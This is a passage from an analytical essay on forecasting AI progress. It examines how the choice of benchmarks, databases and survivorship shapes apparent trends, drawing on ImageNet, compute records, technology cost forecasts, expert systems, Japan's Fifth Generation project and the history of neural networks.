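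An older contest, PASCAL VOC, began in 2005, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by the organisers Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describes a public set of images, standard scoring software and an annual competition. One task was object detection, in which a system must find each object in a photograph and draw a box around it. The score, mean average precision, is 100% for a system that finds every object without false alarms.

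Girshick and colleagues report that progress on this task was slow from 2010 to 2012, with small gains from combining existing systems or varying methods that already worked. Their own system then applied an AlexNet-style network to parts of each image and scored 53.7% on the 2010 version of the test, compared with 40.4% for the best earlier system. As inventors of a new method, they had a reason to call the previous years slow, but they present this as the general view in the field.

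The gain of 13.3 points equals about 13 years of earlier progress if scores had been rising by 1 point a year, or about four years if they had been rising by 3. Either way, the contest that was already running when the older methods levelled off shows a stall and then a leap, while the ImageNet results don't go back far enough to show a stall.

The paper also has a fairly well-controlled comparison of designed and learned features. An earlier system from the University of Amsterdam used the same method to find parts of an image that might contain an object, but described them with designed features. It scored 35.1%, while the new system scored 50.2% before a final step that adjusted the position of the boxes. But the researchers had first trained the new system's network on the ImageNet photographs, and they attribute 8 points to later adjusting it for the detection task. The two systems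 were therefore compared on the same test but trained on different amounts of data, and a change in the method driving AI progress often comes with new resources of this kind.

### Why some measures last

PASCAL VOC held its last competition in 2012. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the ImageNet classification contest ended in 2017, when the winning error rate was 2.25%, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The Swedish association stopped updating its chess list at the end of 2023. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses the same list, so its chart also ends in 2023.

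A measure lasts only while somebody maintains it, so long series are themselves survivors. The ImageNet contest came closer to fading out than its reputation suggests. Its organisers list 11 teams in 2010, 4 in 2011 and 6 in 2012, then 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014, after AlexNet's win. We can't know whether the contest would have continued if AlexNet had arrived three years later, but a contest with falling entries and slowing gains is an obvious candidate for cancellation.

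Suppose, for illustration, that a measure has a 95% chance of surviving any year in which scores rise and an 80% chance of surviving a flat year. Over five years, 77% of measures with steady gains would survive, but only 33% of those with no gains would. If the two kinds were equally common at first, stalled measures would make up only 30% of the survivors.

The chess list survived its five flat years, perhaps because the association tested programs itself, without needing research teams to enter, and because chess has a large audience outside AI. A single Elo scale could also stay useful for decades because ratings have no fixed maximum, whereas an error rate can't fall below zero. These advantages are unusual, which is a reason not to treat chess as typical of AI.

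AI Impacts' choice of cases introduces both kinds of selection effect. Its researchers chose measures partly because data were easy to find, and often dropped measures when data were not, which favours measures that people kept up. But they were also looking for jumps, and *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) cautions that its 38 trends therefore give only a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Neither chess nor image recognition, which were both among those trends, produced a ten-year discontinuity. For chess, this is moderate evidence of steady progress while computers were getting faster and programmers were refining the same kind of program. For image recognition, it is weak evidence, since the earlier trend was one year long and the older contest points to a stall.

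## Databases of AI models and other technologies, and what they leave out

A forecaster who wants to know how typical chess and image recognition are needs many more cases. Several groups have built databases, some of AI models and some of technologies in general, from transistors to bridges. Each group needs a rule for what to include, and that rule partly determines how smooth progress looks in its database.

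### How an AI model gets into the record

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in each system's final training run. Compute is an input to training, so a chart of it doesn't show how well the systems worked.

To be included, a system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet one of four criteria for importance: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in the state of the art, or use in a notable setting. Citations take years to build up, so the researchers relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onward.

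The requirement that a system learn from data excludes all programs that ran on hand-written rules, including expert systems. The dataset therefore can't show the switch from rules to statistical learning, one of the largest changes in the field's history. The requirement to advance the state of the art excludes learning systems that disappointed people. The dataset has 19 systems from the 58 years before 2010, about one every three years, so a stall of several years would be hard to see.

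Compute in these systems doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to Moore's law, and about every six months after that. The researchers found that growth sped up around 2010, but they found no jump in compute.

Sevilla and colleagues also removed systems that had used unusually little compute for their time. They set the cut-off at two standard deviations below the average, on a logarithmic scale, of systems published within a year and a half. This removed five of the 123 systems, often from new areas such as poker or hide-and-seek. They first picked out the outliers by eye, then set the threshold to match. They used the same method to put the models since late 2015 that had used the most compute into a separate trend. Other cut-offs for that group changed the doubling times by about a month. Drawing two trends was also a judgement, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.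 A single trend would have shown growth slowing a little after 2017.

Earlier lists led to very different estimates of how fast compute was growing. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used 15 systems and found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Alex Lyzhov added seven later systems and found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Estimates based on short lists of record-setters are especially sensitive to which systems are included. When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at systems that had set a new record for compute, they found a doubling time of about a year since 2016 if they included AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, two Go-playing programs that used far more compute than was typical at the time. Without those two, the doubling time was about the same as in 2010–2015, roughly seven months.

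### Which way the compute record leans

The researchers list biases in their dataset. It favours systems from academic papers, because companies publish less and some papers omit the training time. It also favours papers in English, which they don't think matters much, and models that struck them as notable, which tend to be large and recent.

They guess that this last preference makes the doubling time look too long, because compute in the largest models grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months. Adding more small experiments would shorten the recent doubling time but slightly lengthen the one before 2010, because obscure papers from the 1970s are harder to find than obscure papers from 2015. Together, these guesses imply that a fuller record would show slower growth before deep learning and faster growth after it, with a sharper bend at the driver switch than the one on the chart.

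The effect is probably small. From 2010 to 2022 the doubling time was 5.6 months with or without the 21 largest of the 98 systems. From 2016 onward it was 6.7 months with the large models and 5.9 without them.

Epoch AI has since expanded the collection to 3,731 models, of which it labels 1,128 (30%) "notable". According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model must be reliably documented, have a learning component and have actually been trained. A notable model must also be highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, historically significant or an advance on the state of the art.

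These rules have changed over time. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no cost threshold. The citation threshold is now 5,000, and there is a cost threshold of $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. Such changes can alter a chart of notable models even when no new models have been trained.

The cost rule is awkward for charts of compute because it selects models by something very close to what the charts measure. Suppose the models of 2014 used between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and those of 2024 used between 10²² and 10²⁶. The average on that scale rises a million-fold in ten years, doubling every 6.0 months. If cost is the only criterion and it excludes the 2024 models below 10²⁴, the average rises ten million-fold, and the doubling time appears to be 5.2 months. Models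 also enter through citations or use, which weakens the effect, but Sevilla and colleagues expected their own rules to have the opposite effect.

Readers can partly check this. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that since July 2025 the documentation has covered every model in the database, rather than only the notable ones. A trend that looks the same with and without the notability filter is safer to rely on than one that doesn't. But even the full database includes only learned models that somebody documented, so it still leaves out rule-based programs.

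### When the bigger training run also has the better method

Another part of AI's progress is algorithmic, meaning that better methods reach the same result with less data or computation. Researchers can estimate this part from a database of past models by calculating how much of each improvement comes from extra data and compute, then attributing the rest to the passage of time. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out a problem with this approach, using a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues as his example. AI companies try their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a training run to pay for, so the size of the run may depend on the quality of the method, which the database doesn't record.

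Suppose that each doubling of training data or algorithmic efficiency adds one point to a model's score. A large lab and a small lab both double their efficiency every year, but the large lab is always one doubling ahead.

| Year | Lab | Doublings of data | Doublings of efficiency (hidden) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Large | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Small | 2 | 1 | 3 |
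| 2 | Large | 4 | 2 | 6 |

An analyst who sees only data and scores compares the two labs in the same year. The large lab has four times as much data and scores three points higher, so each doubling of data seems to be worth 1.5 points. From year 1 to year 2, each lab quadruples its data and gains three points, exactly what the analyst would expect from the extra data alone. The analyst concludes that algorithms did not improve, although their efficiency doubled.

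If the small lab has the better methods instead, the scores are 1 and 2 in year 1 and 4 and 5 in year 2. Two extra doublings of data go with only one extra point, so each doubling seems to be worth half a point. Growth in data then seems to account for only one of the three points gained between the years. At half a point per doubling, the other two points look like four doublings of efficiency in a single year, when the true figure is still one.

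Whitfill's proof covers the general case, in simplified form. If *L* is a model's loss (its prediction error), *D* its training data, *Y* the year and *ε* the lab's hidden advantage in methods, then

ln *L* = ln *B* − *β* ln *D* − *β*_year(*Y* − *Y*₀) − *βε*

where *B* is a constant and *Y*₀ is the starting year. The yearly rate of algorithmic progress is *β*_year/*β*. If better methods go with larger datasets, the estimate of that rate is too low, and if they go with smaller datasets, it is too high. The result needs only mild conditions: datasets have grown, more data helps, algorithms have improved, and the link between method and dataset size is not too strongly negative.

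To see how large the error could be, Whitfill took the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, set the true rate at 45% a year, and simulated the hidden differences between labs 1,000 times for each correlation between method and dataset size. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed the labs differ.

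The sign of the correlation is unknown. Companies with the most data may also have the best engineers, which would make it positive. But a company whose methods already put it in the lead has less reason to pay for a giant dataset, which would make it negative. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put *β* at about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the historical data, which suggests a negative correlation. If hidden differences between labs explained the whole gap, the historical estimate would overstate algorithmic progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

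The estimates are even less useful for judging whether algorithms improved smoothly, because the 2024 study assumes that every lab's algorithms improve at the same constant exponential rate. If a new source of progress had produced most of the gains in a single year, the fit would spread them over the whole period as a somewhat higher yearly rate.

### Fifty-three technologies that got cheaper

Databases of other technologies are smaller than Epoch AI's but cover a much wider range of products, and one supports a strong case for trusting trend lines. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested cost forecasts on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and dozens of industrial chemicals.

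They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as the random walk with drift described earlier, a fixed yearly change plus noise, and forecast by adding the average yearly change to the latest value. To test this on past data, they took each technology and each possible starting year, used only the six years of data up to that year (five yearly changes) to forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

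The model also predicts how wrong the forecasts should be. With *m* past changes and a forecast *τ* years ahead, the average squared error, measured against the yearly noise estimated from the same data, should be

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term appears because each future year adds a new shock, and the *τ*²/*m* term because an error in the estimated rate has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. The fraction in front accounts for the noise also being estimated. With *m* = 5, the typical forecast error is about 1.5 times the yearly noise one year ahead and 7.7 times ten years ahead.

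The actual errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond removed the difference by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. With this adjustment, which was the same for every technology, the errors for very different products and forecast distances followed a single distribution. So the noise in past costs gives a fair idea of how far off a forecast might be, even with few data.

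A trend can be real, and a forecast of it well calibrated, even if the path is not smooth. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years, with yearly noise of about 15%. A forecast from 2013 puts the 2030 price at about 18% of the 2013 price, but with a 5% chance that the price will be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

### The series that failed the entry test

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, most of them from a Santa Fe Institute database where the main criterion for inclusion was that data could be found. They then kept only the technologies that were clearly improving, dropping the 13 whose fall in cost was not statistically significant at the 10% level.

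| Sector | Series available | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 43 | 4 |
| Energy | 10 | 6 |
| Hardware | 4 | 0 |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 1 |
| Food | 4 | 2 |
| Genomics | 1 | 0 |

Most of the energy series dropped out, including crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines and nuclear power. Of the 53 series that remained, 39 are for chemicals, and their data stop around 1972, when the book they came from was published. The results for the 53 technologies therefore mostly reflect the chemical industry in the post-war decades.

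The paper opens by comparing coal, nuclear power and solar panels, which all produce electricity. Coal's inflation-adjusted price has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear and solar power both began in the 1950s. The cost of nuclear electricity has since risen by a factor of two or three, while the price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. Only solar is in the forecasting test, because nuclear power failed the significance test and coal was not among the 66 series. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known that solar would end up in the test and nuclear would not. For decades, expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

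The filter also uses information from the future. Farmer and Lafond judged whether each technology was improving from its whole series, including the years used to test the model's forecasts. If a technology got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten, it would probably fail the filter and be left out of the test, although a forecaster in year ten would have extended the falling line and been badly wrong. Large reversals are therefore rarer in the remaining series than they were in reality.

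A 10% test passes about one trendless series in ten by luck, so if none of the 66 technologies had been improving, six or seven would have passed. Fifty-three passed, which means that most of the trends are real. But the test often excludes technologies that improve slowly. With 20 yearly changes and yearly noise of 10%, a technology with an underlying cost decline of 1% a year would pass only about one time in five. The 13 excluded series were probably a mixture of slow progress, no progress and, in the case of nuclear power, rising costs.

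Farmer and Lafond tested whether their results depend on the choice of data by removing a random half of the technologies, 10,000 times. The pattern of error growth stayed the same. But they drew every half from the 53 survivors, so the check shows that no single survivor drives the result, not how including the thirteen missing technologies would have affected it.

They also found that technologies which improved faster had noisier costs, with an R² of 0.87, and they suggest a trade-off between risk and return as one explanation. The filter would produce part of this pattern by itself. A noisy series passes the test only if it improves fast enough to stand out from its noise, so slow, noisy ones such as American corn (a fall of 2% a year, with noise of 17%) drop out. Survivorship creates the same false link between risk and return among shares. But the filter doesn't remove fast improvers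 with little noise, and few of the 53 fit that description, so some of the link is probably real.

The choice of 53 technologies is reasonable for many purposes. Someone forecasting solar prices in 2013 had 33 years of falling costs to work from, so technologies with long records of improvement are the right comparison. They are a much worse comparison for a new approach to AI with five good years behind it. Its reference class should include technologies that looked good for five years and then stopped, which the filter tends to remove.

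### Moore's law as everybody's example

Selection can also create the appearance of a slowdown. Economists who believe that technological progress is slowing often cite Moore's law, since it takes more and more research to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. They also cite crop yields. But people think of transistor counts and crop yields as measures of progress because both rose so much in the past, and measures that never rose don't get studied for a slowdown.

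A measure picked for its past success will tend to do less well afterwards, because part of that success was usually luck. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose 50 technologies improve by 5% a year on average. Their long-run rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and luck in each decade adds independent variation of the same size. The best of the 50 will have improved by about 11.4% a year in the first decade, but will improve by only 8.2% a year, on average, in the next. It will seem to have slowed by more than a quarter, although its long-run rate has not changed.

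Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts were slightly too optimistic, as actual progress was slower than the trend implied. The difference was small enough to be chance for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and the data are sparse beyond that. Their filter had already removed many of the technologies whose progress reversed, so an unfiltered set would probably have shown a larger shortfall.

Regression to the mean is only a tendency, and some winners keep winning. Vaccines, for example, have a long record of success, and the rapid development of Covid-19 vaccines suggested that the field was speeding up. As with the surviving paradigms earlier, a winner's record should be discounted less when the candidates really differ. In the 53 series, milk got about 2% cheaper a year and transistors about 39%, a gap that luck over 38 years can't plausibly explain. A technology as far ahead as transistors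 should therefore lose much less of its lead than the 50-technology example implies.

People now cite AI as the main example of rapid progress, as they once cited transistors, with solar power close behind. Because AI is singled out for its speed, it is reasonable to expect somewhat slower progress than its recent pace, even without a theory of why it might slow. This argument applies only to the average rate, and a technology could regress to the mean gradually or through a sudden stall.

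### A collection of jumps

AI Impacts was looking for jumps when it chose its cases. It says it gathered about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. It then looked for data and ended up with 38 trends.

Twenty of the 38 trends (53%) had at least one jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress. Twelve (32%) had a jump worth at least a hundred years that the researchers also judged to be a clear break from an established trend. Both shares are high because of how the researchers chose the trends, though they may have missed jumps in some trends because they examined only a limited period.

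Their results also show how much a jump depends on what somebody decides to measure and what shape of trend they expect:

| Case | One way of looking | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | About 7,000 years ahead in energy per unit of weight | No clear progress in energy per dollar |
| Tonnage of the largest Royal Navy ships, 1637–1876 | Eleven jumps of ten years or more, with a linear or exponential trend | None, with a hyperbolic trend |
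| Land speed record | No jump of ten years, with one line through all the records | Four such jumps, with several separate lines |

Someone can make the history of technology look smooth by measuring explosives by energy per dollar, fitting a hyperbolic curve to the ship data and drawing one line through the land speed records, or make it look jagged by doing the opposite. Missing records can also make progress look more abrupt than it was. Two early improvements in cotton ginning, in 1747 and 1788, each look like more than a thousand years of progress at once, but AI Impacts suspects that this is because little is known about earlier gins.

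### Drawing from a list that nobody made for the purpose

A fairer base rate would come from technologies that weren't selected for having sudden jumps. One forecaster took 50 entries from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology and read about each. He judged that 19 had advanced suddenly at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He assumed that only a third of those 12 would hold up under a strict check against data, which lowers the share to 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' 32%.

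The two projects overlap on eight technologies, which gives a rough check on his judgement. He had rated seven of the eight as plausible cases of a big jump, and AI Impacts found a large, clear jump in three of them. Applying that rate to all 12 technologies he rated plausible gives about five out of 50, or 10%, not far from his estimate. Seven cases is a very small sample, and AI Impacts may have missed jumps that were poorly recorded. Its researchers did not count the fall in book prices after the printing press, for example, because the earlier trend was too unclear.

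Readers of the survey also worried that some entries are much broader than others. Robotics covers hundreds of separate inventions and condoms only a few, so robotics should have more chances to show a jump. In the sample, however, 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones had a big jump. A sudden advance in a small part of a broad field may not change the field much, which would explain why breadth made no difference. AI is also a broad field, and a sudden gain in reading X-rays would matter less to most forecasters than one in writing software.

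Another objection is that a historian who searches enough archives and tries enough measures can make almost any breakthrough look gradual. Wartime radar improved with each version, so a chart of its technical performance might well rise smoothly. But it improved fast enough to make German submarines much less effective, and their crews would not have found the change gradual. On this view, a smooth curve drawn years later doesn't show that anyone at the time could have predicted the change. The story of the tripling IQ was meant to expose this problem of choosing a metric in hindsight.

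Wikipedia's list is also selective, because volunteers write a technology's history only once it is well known. Sudden advances make technologies famous, so 24% is probably too high for technologies in general. Apart from perpetual motion machines, nearly every entry is something that worked.

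## Case histories: expert systems and early neural networks

Expert systems and early neural networks both attracted years of enthusiasm and then stalled. Expert systems, which ran on hand-written rules, boomed in the 1980s, then declined and never recovered as a separate approach. Neural networks went out of favour twice before they dominated the field. People published figures on both at the time, so we can compare those figures with what happened next.

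### How a rule-based program worked

The most famous expert system was XCON, originally called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose from tens of thousands of parts, so nearly every order was different, and someone had to check that the parts would work together. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program that takes an order, works out what to change so that the machine will function, and draws diagrams of how the parts fit together.

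The program keeps a list of facts about the order and a store of if-then rules. Its inference engine looks for a rule whose "if" part matches the facts, carries out the "then" part, and looks again, stopping when no rule applies. Suppose an order includes a disk drive but no cable. The rule "if a drive has no cable, add one" matches, so the program adds a cable. If the cabinet is now full, another rule now matches, and the program adds a second cabinet. McDermott writes that R1 has enough knowledge that at each step it "simply recognizes what to do", so it doesn't have to try many alternatives.

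In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh describes how "knowledge engineers" interviewed experts, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what to change. The inference engine contained no knowledge of computers or medicine, so companies could also sell it without rules, as a "shell" for customers to fill with their own.

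### What people measured

The first release of XCON had 480 rules, by Haigh's count. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years. The number of rules thus doubled about every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, and someone could have drawn this growth as a steady climb on a logarithmic axis.

By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of Middlesex University course notes. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON configured almost every Digital computer and saved the company $25 million a year. Digital later claimed that XCON and a related system together saved it more than $40 million a year.

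Expert systems were hard to maintain. Soloway found that about half of the 6,200 rules in Digital's program changed every year, or about 12 every working day, and that the program was getting harder to change even though it still performed well. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. At a generous guess of $150,000 each, they would have cost about $9 million a year, so by Digital's own figures the systems still saved more than they cost. Few companies had savings that large to offset the cost, and Haigh largely blames this for the collapse of the market.

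None of these numbers is a score on a fixed benchmark that could also test other kinds of programs. The accuracy figure comes closest, but it covered only one company's orders and could rise only a few more points. So the decline of expert systems couldn't have appeared as a plateau on a state-of-the-art curve.

### A decline in some figures and growth in others

At the start of 1990 the people who sold expert systems were still optimistic. In Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), the newsletter editor Paul Harmon counted several hundred large or medium-sized systems at work and several thousand smaller ones. He thought the market was in its best shape for three years, although several vendors had gone out of business in 1987 and 1988. Sales of the tools for building expert systems had grown, but much less than he had forecast a year earlier:

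| Type of tool | Sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Sold in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | 237 |

Harmon originally put the 1988 sales of mid-sized tools at 4,500, then lowered the number after finding that it included European sales. The correction changed his result for 1989 from flat sales to 29% growth. He admits that his figures came from vendors and guesswork, and that his estimates usually turned out to be a little high when he later got better information.

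A few years later, a US Commerce Department survey, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, found that AI vendors' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993. Expert systems were still the best-selling kind of AI, with a North American market of about $350 million in 1993. But four public vendors lost a combined $106 million over those six years, on revenue of $473 million.

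In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) tracked down by telephone a subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by their owners, while about a third were thriving. If they disappeared at a constant rate, about a fifth were lost each year. Unusually, the sample was drawn from a list made before anyone knew the outcome. Even so, it probably overstates the technology's success, because the catalogue left out projects that never became commercial applications, and systems that nobody remembered would have been hard to trace.

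Gill found that most of the short-lived expert systems ended because users didn't accept them, developers left, the handover for maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because of technical or economic failure. Expert systems are therefore weaker evidence that methods reach technical limits than people often assume. They show that adoption of a method can stall while its technical results are still good.

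Whether expert systems were rising or falling around 1990 therefore depends on the measure:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in XCON | 1980–1987 | Up about 13-fold |
| Revenue of AI vendors | 1988–1993 | More than doubled |
| Systems from the 1987 catalogue | 1987–1992 | About a third still thriving |
| Mentions of "expert systems" in books | 1990s | Down steeply |

The last row comes from Google's count of phrases in a large collection of English texts, which Haigh uses to date the slump. At its peak in the late 1980s, the term was as common as "artificial intelligence". But word counts can exaggerate a decline, because people may keep the technique and drop the name. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, explains that companies built rule processing into Oracle's and other database software. At a yearly conference for AI applications already in use, 12 of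 30 paper titles in 1989 had "expert" or "knowledge" in them, assuming none had both, and 5 of 18 still did in 1996.

None of the long-run charts in the earlier sections includes expert systems. METR's and Epoch's charts start too late, and the compute databases include only systems that learn from data. This omission didn't require anyone to hide a bad result, but it leaves out a technology that, by Senator's account, attracted about $1 billion in investment in 1985 alone.

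A chart of rule counts would mislead in the opposite direction. Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1983 to write down everyday knowledge as rules, received more than $500 million and now has 30 million rules, almost 5,000 times as many as XCON had in 1987. But it did not become the system Lenat envisioned, one that could learn everything else by reading.

### Japan's target in logical inferences per second

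Measures of performance also disappear. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers for AI. ICOT, the institute that ran it, chose logic as the foundation. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference from stored knowledge as the central function of future computers, so it made sense to measure a machine's speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS).

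An inference here is one step in which the machine matches a question against a rule or a fact. To determine whether Ann is Cara's grandmother, it might first apply the rule that a grandmother is the mother of a parent, then look up that Ann is Bob's mother and that Bob is Cara's father. That makes three inferences. A machine running at 100 million LIPS could answer about 33 million such questions a second.

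Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues estimated that an early ICOT machine they designed ran at 20,000 to 30,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS), far below the target of 100 million for the final system. The final system met that target. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, gives the speed of the finished parallel machines as about 100 million LIPS, and another official assessment, *Evaluation Report*, attributes this speed to the use of many processors at once. In an American evaluation, *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993), Feigenbaum gives a higher figure of 150 million, which is within the planned range.

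An increase from 25,000 to 100 million LIPS is 4,000-fold, or 12 doublings. The project lasted about ten years, so LIPS doubled at least once every ten months, which is closer to the pace of METR's line than to Moore's law. The comparison is rough because the two machines ran different versions of the logic language, and Tärnlund remarks that the later LIPS "may not quite be the original LIPS". But a small change in the definition can't account for much of a 4,000-fold gain.

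The project nevertheless came to be seen as a failure. Its applications never got beyond demonstrations, according to Feigenbaum, and the Japanese computer makers lost interest because customers had nothing useful to run and the software depended on Prolog, a logic language outside the mainstream. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million. A New York Times story from the end of the project, reproduced by San José State University, reported that the government was offering the software free to anyone.

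Tärnlund judged the project by its research plan, and by that standard it succeeded. This set aside the project's larger vision of intelligent machines for the whole economy, which it didn't achieve. Both judgements are defensible, but only the judgement that it failed has lasted. People stopped caring about LIPS when they stopped expecting logic to be the basis of AI, so today's charts of AI's progress leave out one of the steepest curves of the 1980s.

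The speed of logic machines, measured in logical inferences per second (LIPS), rose until people stopped building them, but the curve is missing from the history because metrics are chosen in hindsight. If logic machines had become the basis of today's AI, somebody would probably have plotted LIPS from 1982 onward as the natural measure of progress, and the trend would have looked like a law. A forecaster who trusted that trend in 1992 would have correctly predicted the hardware's speed for as long as anybody kept building it, but would have been wrong to think that speed mattered.

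### Neural networks, dropped twice

The earliest successful neural network was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s with money from the US Navy. In the perceptron's simplest form, each input is on or off and has a weight. The machine adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. When the output is wrong, it raises or lowers those weights a little. It therefore learns from examples, unlike programs that applied rules to symbols.

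In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical critique. Its best-known result is that a single perceptron can't compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t* outputs 1 when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than *t*, and 0 otherwise. It must output 0 when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be below zero. It must output 1 for either input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both greater than *t*, and their sum is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*. But it must also output 0 when both are on, so the sum can't be greater than *t*. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all of these conditions.

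A second layer solves the problem with a hidden unit that switches on only when both inputs are on and has a weight of −2 in the final sum. With weights of 1 for the inputs and a threshold of 0.5, the totals are 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when only one is on, and 0 when both are on. So the proof is about single-layer networks. The open question was how a larger network could learn what its hidden units should do, since the perceptron's learning rule used the error at the output and could not determine which hidden unit had caused it.

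In the official history, Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* showed that progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon them. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) complicates this account by following how the debate closed for Rosenblatt's group, Bernard Widrow's group and a group at the research institute SRI. In a later paper, Olazaran argues that this reading became official because the rival symbolic approach was gaining power, including control over money and careers. Researchers working on the subject had considerable room to interpret the results differently. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history again.

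Papert (1988) writes that the standard history gives him a role in a romance with "fairytale resonances", and he suspects that these add to the excitement around neural networks. He acknowledges that he is not a neutral witness. But he and Olazaran both give reasons to doubt the neat sequence of death and resurrection that best suits a textbook chapter.

The textbooks that Haigh examined show how completely a paradigm can drop out of the record. Patrick Winston's popular AI textbook from MIT never mentioned neural networks, although Winston specialised in learning and vision, both of which they now dominate. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook gave them two sentences, on the grounds that "none of them have met with any degree of success". A student who learned AI from these books and later listed its approaches would probably have left out neural networks.

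The revival came within a few years, with backpropagation, a way to train the hidden layers. It replaces each hard threshold with a smooth curve, so that a tiny change in any weight causes a tiny change in the output. The computer can then work backwards from the error to find how much each weight contributed to it. For each weight, it multiplies the effect of the weight on its hidden unit, the effect of that unit on the output, and the effect of the output on the error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

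By 1993 neural networks were a small business. The Commerce Department described them as long neglected and expected them to grow fast and perhaps overtake expert systems during the following decade. Neural networks did overtake expert systems, but only after researchers had lost interest again. Girshick and colleagues wrote that the networks were used heavily in the 1990s and then fell out of fashion. Interest returned only in 2012, with AlexNet. In the meantime, as Haigh notes, researchers continued the work under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, partly because "artificial intelligence" had come to mean the symbolic approach.

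What a forecaster would have put on a list of successes and failures therefore depends on the date:

| Date of the list | Neural networks | Expert systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Written off | Booming |
| 1993 | Growing after long neglect | Best-selling kind of AI |
| 2005 | Out of fashion again | Mostly absorbed into other software |
| 2026 | The basis of nearly all leading systems | Mostly absorbed into other software |

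Neural networks eventually succeeded, so an approach that looks dead may only be dormant. But AlexNet came 43 years after the critique in *Perceptrons*, and even the 1980s revival came more than 15 years after the book. For a company or government with a ten-year plan, a method that recovers after 43 years has failed. A useful base rate would measure how often an approach kept improving for a stated number of years after its boom began. It could then count neural networks three times, as two stalls and one success that is still continuing.

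The case also shows why a stall can be hard to find on a chart. Sevilla and colleagues' compute record starts in 1952, and it is the only long chart in the earlier sections that goes back far enough to include these early networks. But it measures the size of training runs, not what the networks could do. The contests that would have shown the second stall began after it. There was no shared test in 1969 either, so nobody can say how much neural networks improved before researchers dropped them.

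### The dispute over the first AI winter

Historians disagree about AI's slumps. The usual account has two "AI winters", periods when funding and confidence fell. Senator puts the first from the mid-1970s to 1980 and the second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. The first supposedly began with a 1973 report for the British government's research council, in which the mathematician James Lighthill attacked AI's more ambitious projects. British support collapsed, and funders in the United States started to ask harder questions.

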